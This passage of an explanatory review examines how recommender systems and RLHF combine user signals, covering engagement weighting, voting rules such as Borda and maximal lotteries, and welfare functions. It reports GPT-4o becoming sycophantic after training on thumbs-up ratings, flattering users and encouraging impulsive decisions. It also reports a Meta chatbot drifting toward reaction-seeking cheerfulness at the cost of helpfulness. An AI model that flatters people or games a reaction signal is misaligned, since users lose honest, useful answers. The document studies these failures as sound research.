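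Producers respond to the weights the system uses. In equilibrium, each one puts an effort of $f w_j / a_j$ into behaviour $j$, where $f$ is how much a slightly higher score raises the chance of ranking first, $w_j$ is the weight on the behaviour, and $a_j$ is how hard it is to manipulate. With the best weights in the example, clicks count for twice as much as survey answers. If clicks are four times as easy to manipulate, producers will put eight times as much effort into them as into survey answers.

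Both producers manipulate equally, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the same ranking as before. Her best weights therefore don't depend on strategy-robustness, meaning how hard a behaviour is to manipulate. The producers are worse off because each has to put in effort just to keep up. They do better when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. Faithful behaviours also help them, by widening the gap between the items and leaving less to gain from manipulation. Noise can help or hurt the producers, because manipulation isn't worth the effort when the ranking is mostly luck or when it is so precise that a little manipulation won't change it.

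The cancellation depends on the two producers having the same costs and on their effort not changing the quality of the items. A newspaper that spends time testing headlines may have less time for reporting, in which case its readers would also lose from the contest.

The model also assumes that every behaviour is at least somewhat more likely with the better item. (If one isn't, the system can use its absence instead.) This assumption is harmless with only two items, but a feed has thousands, and a click may be good evidence that someone values a recipe and poor evidence that she values a political argument. When Milli and colleagues simulated many items, their formula closely matched the best weights if all the valued items had the same expected clicks and recommendations, but there was a clear gap if they didn't.

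### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, each with counts of six reactions. They had no survey of what users valued, so they assumed that a "love" reaction showed one unit of value and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. They estimated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the following month's popular links.

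Weights that took noise into account gave users more value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook had used. The noise-aware weights also favoured links that contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites.

The result on value supports the claim that noise matters, but it can't show that "love" measures value, because the test defined value that way. The results on misinformation and site quality depend less on that definition. Some of the noise came from Facebook, which had added random error to the counts to protect privacy, with more added to likes than to the other reactions. A platform working from its own records might therefore arrive at different weights.

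A platform can measure faithfulness more directly by asking users which items they valued, then comparing click and share rates for those items with the rates for the rest. It can estimate noise by retraining its predictor on resampled data. Strategy-robustness is the hardest to measure because producers take time to adapt. Milli and colleagues suggest relying partly on what producers report.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

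*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

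The table gives the differences between the engagement timeline and the newest-first timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
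| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the newest-first timeline. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so a company that measured only time spent would have counted the ranking as a success. Giving each kind of engagement a single weight can't fix this, because engagement seems to mean something different when the subject is politics.

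The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated wishes. They scored each person's answers on roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and were less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline.

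If the aim is to show people what they say they want, the simulated timeline achieves it. Losing contact with opponents is a drawback only if the platform has some further aim, such as a better-informed public, which asking a reader what they want to see does not measure. Milli and colleagues found that the trade-off may be partly avoidable. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by whether the tweets were hostile, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side.

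The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to pick. It also built the timeline from the same answers that define stated preference, so it can't show whether people would be happier with such a feed after a month of using it. Real platforms have survey answers for only a tiny share of posts. Many already predict the missing answers and use those predictions in ranking, but engagement still dominates, partly because it is much easier to predict.

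A more recent study suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, while the correlation for posts that X's ranking promoted was −0.15.

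Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies had almost no correlation with whether a post matched them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Part of that multiplier only offsets the rarity of replies, which made up 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded. The evidence on personal engagement is limited because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

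### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

A thumbs-up should measure people's opinions better than a click or a reply does, because people press it to give an opinion. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the training of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

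OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

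OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no figures for the weights, so it is unclear whether it lowered the weight of the primary signal. It would not have needed to do so to weaken the signal's influence, because adding a new signal to a weighted sum makes the old ones a smaller part of the total even if their weights stay the same.

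OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because the users had responded well.

The company could hardly have detected the problem from the trial, because the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which shared the bias of the training signal. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well on all three.

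OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown the fault. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for stopping a release, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, even when metrics look good.

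A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This changes what is measured. Whether someone is still satisfied after three months may reflect what they value better than a thumbs-up does, but it arrives late and is hard to trace to any one answer. In terms of Milli, Pierson and Garg's formula, it is a more faithful signal but a noisier one.

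### What happens as the weight on user reactions grows

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of different weights, but Meta ran an experiment close to one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. About one message in a thousand receives one. They chose it partly because it correlated with users returning. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's messages with hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of that user still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up ratings.

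They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, so raising the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70 to 54 per cent of the total weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each chatbot, users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts at a weight of 0.1 and 28 per cent more at 0.3. Scores on the helpfulness and safety reward models fell at both weights. The helpfulness score fell further at 0.3, while the safety score fell by a similar amount at both.

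The answers became more cheerful, and when training optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly, so some of the increase in hearts may have come from the chatbot saying goodbye more often. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety signal to counteract the bias.

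They preferred a setting of 0.1, where helpfulness fell only slightly. They could see the trade-off because they had measured helpfulness and safety separately. The correlation of 0.95 measures how well the model predicts hearts, not what hearts mean, so it would not have shown the trade-off.

### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

If reactions are unreliable, a developer might ask people what they want. Many assistants let users describe their preferences on a settings page, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well such statements match the answers people later reward.

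The analysis uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants living in 35 countries. Participants first rated how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including factuality, safety, helpfulness and creativity. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

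Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were proxies for the qualities in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and names represented "factual and informative". The other five, including length and the use of lists, were not covered by the survey. Length mattered most. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points, compared with 0.05 for phrases expressing caution, the proxy for safety.

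It isn't clear that raters are wrong to prefer longer answers. Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and nobody had independently checked whether they were.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. When the text features were used to measure each quality, the average effect of stated priorities was 0.00 points. When the researchers instead used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, a priority one standard deviation higher went with an extra reward of 0.85 points. For example, people who said that factuality mattered did not favour answers full of numbers and names, but they did tend to favour models that other people found factual. A study with only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they want, even though the lack of effect was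 largely due to the features.

Even 0.85 points is small when the answers to a single prompt typically spanned 52 points. The measure also describes a model's general reputation among participants rather than the particular answer, and models that did well on one quality tended to do well on all.

Participants' concrete requests predicted how much credit they gave for length, but their relative priorities among the survey's qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The strength of the link is uncertain because the rules for finding requests in written comments caught only about a fifth of the requests.

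Personal information helped little in predicting which answer a particular person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly in conversations it had not seen. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding demographic information and experience with AI made the predictions worse by 0.55 percentage points. The largest gain, 0.13 points, came from adding concrete requests. Switching to a better model that also used no personal information gained 1.11 points.

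People may want different things even though the gain is small. Chen and colleagues estimated that people vary considerably in how much credit they give for length, and that part of this variation is stable. But when they estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated participants with real, stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations about as low, so six conversations are too few to recover one person's weights. Asking people directly about length might be quicker, but this is untested because the requests in PRISM came from people who had already read the models' answers.

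## Treating disagreement as real and choosing a voting rule

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether assisted dying should be legal. One rater wants the assistant to set out the arguments on both sides, another wants a direct answer, and a third thinks it should decline to discuss the subject. The raters may agree on every relevant fact. Weighting them by the log-odds of their accuracy requires a probability that each is right, but here they can be right only about their own wishes, which all three may have reported perfectly.

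On the social choice view, the developer has the same kind of problem as a country writing an electoral law, because some people will not get what they want and the rule determines who. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) accept that statistical fitting is suitable when people are making noisy estimates of a common truth. They argue that when people's values differ, a developer should judge a rule by whether it satisfies axioms, which are properties it should have whatever the votes are, such as Arrow's conditions.

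This view is also a reason to choose the rule openly. Users will find it much harder to object that a bare majority always gets its way if nobody has described the loss function as a voting rule.

Axioms don't pick a rule by themselves. No rule meets all of Arrow's, and people can disagree about which one to give up.

### Bradley–Terry training as a Borda count

Assume that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, have unlimited data, and let the reward model give each answer any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing scores $r$ to minimise

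$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for every answer $y$:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

Dividing the right side by the number of other answers gives the Borda score of $y$. Dividing the left side by the same number gives the average win rate the fitted model predicts for $y$. So the model gets every answer's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

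If $r(y) > r(y')$, the model predicts that $y$ is more likely than $y'$ to beat any third answer, and more likely than not to beat $y'$ itself. The predicted average win rate of $y$ is therefore higher, and so is its Borda score. Ranking the answers by $r$ thus gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

In the example of nine people, five rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A wins 5/9 of the votes against each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.56. B wins 4/9 of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its score is the average, 0.72. C's score is 0.22. In the fitted scores, B is 0.50 above A and C is 1.02 below A. The table compares the votes with the model's predictions.

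| Preference | Share of the nine people | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 44% | 62% |
| A over C | 56% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. One number per answer can't reproduce these three vote shares, so the fit understates B's lead over C and compensates by overstating B's support against A.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is and what question she was answering.

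Combining criteria in one dataset therefore also produces a Borda count, taken over criteria instead of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half which is less harmful. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, and the model trained on both criteria did so in 25.1 per cent. A harmful answer is often the more helpful one, so its wins on helpfulness partly offset its losses on harmlessness.

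Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the five people who like A best pretend to like B least, A has 10 points, C has 9 and B has 8, so A wins instead of B.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice because they assume the minority's votes are noise. Each $P(y \succ z)$ in the loss then becomes 1 or 0, and an answer's average win rate becomes the share of its comparisons that it wins by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking answers this way is Copeland's rule.

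In the nine-person example, A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none. A now comes first, although the people, their votes and the training method are the same as before. (The labels no longer contradict one another, so the developer has to penalise large scores to stop them growing without limit. The penalty doesn't change the order.)

Replacing the four votes against A with the majority's choice would be a sensible correction if those votes were mistakes. But if the four voters want something else, replacing their votes removes their preferences from the data and makes a 5–4 result count as much as a 9–0 one. This changes the winner, even though an engineer might think of it as data cleaning.

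### Near-copies of an answer

In RLHF, the candidates are the answers a developer has sampled, rather than a list set by electoral law. These answers usually come from a language model that tends to give the same answer in several wordings.

Adding a fourth answer to the example can change the Borda winner even if nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. Say the new answer is a slightly worse version of A that all nine people rank just below A. A beats it unanimously, so A's Borda score rises from 0.56 to 0.70. B loses to it by 5 to 4, as it already does to A, so B's score falls from 0.72 to 0.63 and A takes first place.

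It can also happen when people don't care which wording of A they get. If a developer samples eight wordings of A and the votes between any two of them split evenly, each wording scores 0.512 and B scores 0.506. With six wordings, B would still win.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a way to make a reward model robust to approximate clones. If a near-copy of an answer is added, the copy should get almost the same score as the original, and the other scores should barely change. They place the answers in a space where distance represents difference in content, for example by using the numerical representations that language models compute for text. Each answer $y$ then gets a weight, $w(y)$, equal to the probability that it is the sampled answer nearest to a random point in the space. An answer with many near neighbours gets a small weight because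 it shares its region with them.

They multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of the two answers:

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big),$$

and add a small penalty on large scores, weighted in the same way. If the eight wordings of A share the weight that A had alone, B comes first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones in general. They also tried it on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of raters, and found that near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

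The proof assumes that people vote almost evenly between answers that are close together in the space. The slightly worse version of A, which all nine people rejected, breaks that assumption if it is very close to A. B would stay ahead in that case too if the copy took half of A's weight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A developer also has to choose how to measure distance. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may mean opposite things, but a poor measure would place them close together and make them share a weight.

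### Reward models that overrule everyone

Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because a single network scores all the answers and changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues study a simple version of this restriction, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features and training sets only the weights.

Suppose an answer can include a worked example, a joke or a list of sources. A third of the raters value the example at 3 and the other two additions at −1 each. Another third feel the same way about the joke, and the rest about the sources. An answer with all three additions is worth 1 to every rater, so they all prefer it to the plain answer. But if raters compare the plain answer with one that has any single addition, two thirds vote against the addition.

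If the data contain ten comparisons of each single addition for every comparison between the full answer and the plain one, Bradley–Terry training gives each addition a weight of −0.37. The full answer then scores 1.1 less than the plain one, although it won every vote between them. A reward model that fitted a separate score for each answer would have ranked the full answer first.

Unlike this example, a theorem by Ge and colleagues doesn't depend on uneven data. They prove that a linear reward model can rank two answers against a unanimous preference even when everyone has compared every pair. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. Such a ranking violates the axiom that economists call Pareto optimality, which every standard voting method satisfies. Unanimous preferences are rare in practice, as Halpern and colleagues concede, but they are the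 strongest evidence of agreement that votes can provide, and this method can overrule them.

The same rules fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking that the reward model can express. In the nine-person example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but Bradley–Terry training returns B, A, C even when each option's score can be set freely.

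Training on majority labels can fix the second failure but not the first. Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choices must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds on Copeland's count of majority contests and never reverses a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms and two others: an answer that a majority ranks first wins, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking can't make it lose.

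### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Counting majority wins can fail to pick a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's example, three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each answer has one majority win and the same Borda score, so both rules return a three-way tie.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats. Let $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $z$. The distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if, for every answer $z$,

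$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0.$$

For the three groups, the only maximal lottery chooses each answer a third of the time. If an assistant instead gave A half the time and B and C a quarter each, a rival that always answered C would win 54 per cent of the comparisons. When one answer beats all the others, as A does in the nine-person example, the lottery always chooses that answer.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend this rule for language models, partly because the economists Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt had shown in 2020 that it is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. They also prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims at the same distribution. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It treats training as a game in which two models answer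 the same prompt and a random person picks the better answer. The target is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For this, developers need only a way to predict which of two answers people will prefer, not a reward model. In practice, they train the language model against its own answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with two billion parameters, which they asked to name its favourite colour from red, blue and green. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from each population and trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another by self-play. Two fifths of the first population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the rest ranked them blue, red, green. The RLHF model almost always answered red, the Borda winner, while the self-play model almost always answered blue,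 which a majority ranked first. When they removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. When the population's preferences formed a three-way cycle, the self-play model chose each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although nothing in the data justified that choice.

These results confirm that training behaves as the theory predicts when there is one prompt and three possible words. They can't show how well self-play approximates a maximal lottery over long answers to many prompts.

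The lotteries also have faults. Moving an answer up in someone's ranking can lower the probability that the lottery picks it. Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. One answer can also win every time with a majority of only 51 to 49.

### Answers in proportion to their support

When people split almost evenly between two answers, RLHF and Nash learning both give all the probability to the slightly more popular one, if nothing holds the model close to its starting point. If a few people switch sides, all the probability moves to the other answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the model give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

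One way to do this is to draw a person at random and return her favourite. Pairwise votes don't contain enough information for that, because two populations with different favourites can produce the same vote shares on every pair. But the votes do limit how many people can have a given favourite. Anyone who likes answer $y$ best votes for it in every comparison, so their share of the population is at most its lowest win rate,

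$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(y) = u(y)/\sum_z u(z)$. In the nine-person example, the limits are 5/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 0 for C, which happen to equal the shares of people who rank each answer first. The table shows how often each rule returns each answer.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0% | 100% | 0% |
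| Copeland | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Population-proportional | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The method satisfies Pareto optimality, and moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. It also limits manipulation. If a share $w$ of the population has the same favourite, they can't raise its probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting their other preferences. Under Borda's rule or a maximal lottery, a group smaller than the whole population can sometimes raise its favourite's probability to 1.

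The guarantee of proportionality is weaker. With $M$ answers, no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every answer more than $2/M$ of the probability that its share of first choices would justify. Near-copies cause trouble here too. If a developer adds a second wording of A and people split evenly between the two wordings, A's limit falls only from 5/9 to 1/2, and the copy also has a limit of 1/2. Together the two wordings get 69 per cent of the probability, and B's share drops from 44 per cent to 31 per cent.

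Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always returns the Condorcet winner when there is one gives no probability to anybody else's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves gradually from proportional answers to the answer with the highest limit. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's choice at the proportional end beat a randomly drawn film 60 per cent of the time, and every film's probability was at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices. RLHF and Nash learning beat the random film 78 and 77 per cent of the time, but gave some people's favourites no probability. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on real prompts, using GPT-4.1 in place of human raters, the trade-off was much less clear. They suspect that GPT-4.1's errors in grouping the model's answers hid part of the effect.

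The win rate is the wrong test for someone who values proportionality, since it rewards a model for pleasing the majority. But proportionality as defined here has a drawback that the film experiment doesn't measure. It counts only first choices, so an answer gets no credit for being everyone's second favourite. In the nine-person example, four people would get their least favourite answer more than half the time.

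### How much welfare a method can lose

Pairwise votes leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The information matters a great deal to poorer students, but they are a minority, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

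Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large such losses can be. They assume that each person $i$ assigns each answer $y$ a value $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$, where $b$ is a rationality coefficient like the one for robot feedback. A method's distortion is the ratio, in the worst possible population, of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as one given everyone's values.

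To see where the loss comes from, suppose that $b$ is 5 and that the poorer 19 per cent of students value including the grant information at 1 and leaving it out at 0, while the other 81 per cent value including it at 0 and leaving it out at 0.1. The poorer students then choose the information 99 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 38 per cent of the time because they hardly care. The information gets 49.5 per cent of the votes and narrowly loses. Leaving it out gives students an average value of 0.081, compared with 0.19 for including it, so the distortion is 2.3.

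The noise in people's choices helped. If everyone had voted strictly for what they preferred, the information would have lost by 81 to 19, and the votes would not have reflected how little the majority cared. Noisy votes partly reflect strength of preference, but not enough to determine it, because the same 49.5 per cent could come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. In a related result, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average scores, even with two people, two answers and unlimited comparisons.

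Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

When $b$ is 5, this is 2.53, so for some population even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the highest possible average value. They also show how much worse particular methods can be as $b$ grows.

| Method | With no limit on how far training moves the model | With such a limit |
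|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about $b/2$ | at least about $b/2$ |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | about $b/2$ | about $b/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | between about $b$ and a multiple of $b^2$ | grows at least exponentially in $b$ |

The last column is closer to practice, because developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In that setting, there is no upper limit for RLHF if the developer's choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other answer. Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the developer samples the pairs.

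This is a strong argument for Nash learning if a developer wants to protect average welfare against the worst case. It doesn't show that RLHF usually does worse. In the film experiment, the two methods won almost equally often, although win rates are not the same as welfare. The measure also assumes that people's values share a common scale and that the average is what matters, so someone who cares most about the worst-off would want a different measure.

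### The case for broadly acceptable answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it counterintuitive that RLHF chooses red when most people rank blue first. A supporter of Borda's rule can reply that red is everyone's first or second choice, while two in five people like blue least. For an assistant that must give everyone the same answer, avoiding strong objections may be a better aim than satisfying a narrow majority. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe the Borda winner as a compromise that scores well across the population, in contrast to answers that polarise people.

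Siththaranjan and colleagues express an answer's Borda score as the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. However strongly someone feels about an answer, she can do no more than rank it first or last. This limit hurts the students who need grants, but it also protects everyone else from a few people with extreme wishes. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be quite dangerous.

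One traditional objection is that the rule favors bland answers, because an answer that nobody minds can beat one that many people love and others hate. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Few people want a bland poem, but a public service may need a bland answer to a question about assisted dying.

The near-copies are a more serious problem for this defence. An answer can look broadly acceptable because the developer happened to sample many weak alternatives to it, so the defence works only if the set of answers is balanced or is corrected with something like Procaccia and colleagues' weights. People must also find their second choices acceptable. In the nine-person example, the five people who rank B second value it at only 0.1, which their rankings don't show.

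## Weighing gains and losses with a welfare function

In the college chatbot example, leaving out the grant information won a narrow vote, even though each poorer student lost ten times as much as anyone else gained. A welfare function accounts for the size of those gains and losses.

To use a welfare function, a developer needs to measure different people's gains and losses on a common scale. She must also decide whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Because the size of the numbers people report affects the result, they can gain influence by exaggerating.

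### The power mean

Let $u_i > 0$ be the value of an answer to person $i$, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The weighted power mean is

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses this family because it contains the best-known welfare functions and follows from a few plausible conditions. One condition is that multiplying everyone's values by the same number should not change the order of the options.

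- At $p = 1$ it is the average, which economists call utilitarian welfare.
- At $p = 0$ the formula is undefined, and its limit is the geometric mean, $\prod_i u_i^{w_i}$, or Nash welfare.
- As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the value to the worst-off person, or egalitarian welfare. The weights then have no effect.

A small gain for person $i$ raises $M_p$ in proportion to $w_i u_i^{p-1}$. Suppose the weights are equal. At $p = 1$, everyone's gains count the same. At $p = 0$, a gain for someone with $u_i = 0.1$ counts ten times as much as an equal gain for someone with $u_i = 1$, and at $p = -1$ it counts a hundred times as much. When $p > 1$, the power mean favours uneven outcomes.

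In the nine-person example, five people value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and four value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. With equal weights, the power means are as follows. (For $p \le 0$, an answer that anyone values at zero scores zero.)

| $p$ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.22 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | B |
| Towards minus infinity | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | B |

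For positive $p$, A beats B when $5 > 5 \times 0.1^p + 4$, which means $p > \log_{10} 5$, or about 0.70. C never wins. Two developers who agree on every value in the example can therefore choose different answers if one sets $p$ at 0.8 and the other at 0.6.

### Which comparisons each case needs

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list which power means make sense under different assumptions about comparability between people. They keep Arrow's conditions but strengthen the ban on dictators by requiring that the rule treat everyone alike.

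| What the developer can compare between people | Power means available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None, by Arrow's theorem |
| Gains and losses | Average |
| Levels | Worst-off or best-off person |
| Gains, losses and levels | Average, worst-off or best-off person |
| All of these, with a meaningful zero | Any $p$ |

The choice of zero point matters for every $p$ between the values that rank options by the average and by the worst-off person. If everyone in the nine-person example adds 0.1 to all their values, every gain and loss stays the same, and A still has the higher average. But A now overtakes B at $p = 0.39$ instead of $0.70$, so A now wins at $p = 0.5$.

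The geometric mean doesn't need a common unit. If the four people double all their numbers, every answer's geometric mean rises by the same factor and the order stays the same. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that when each person's scale has a meaningful zero and no value is negative, a weighted geometric mean is the only kind of continuous rule that works. If values can be negative, only a dictatorship works. A developer who can't compare people's units might therefore choose $p = 0$, but she must know the point at which an answer becomes worthless to each person.

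### Putting scores on a common scale

Developers often rescale scores before combining them. Range normalisation subtracts each person's lowest score and divides by the gap between her lowest and highest, so everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts her average score and divides by the standard deviation of her scores.

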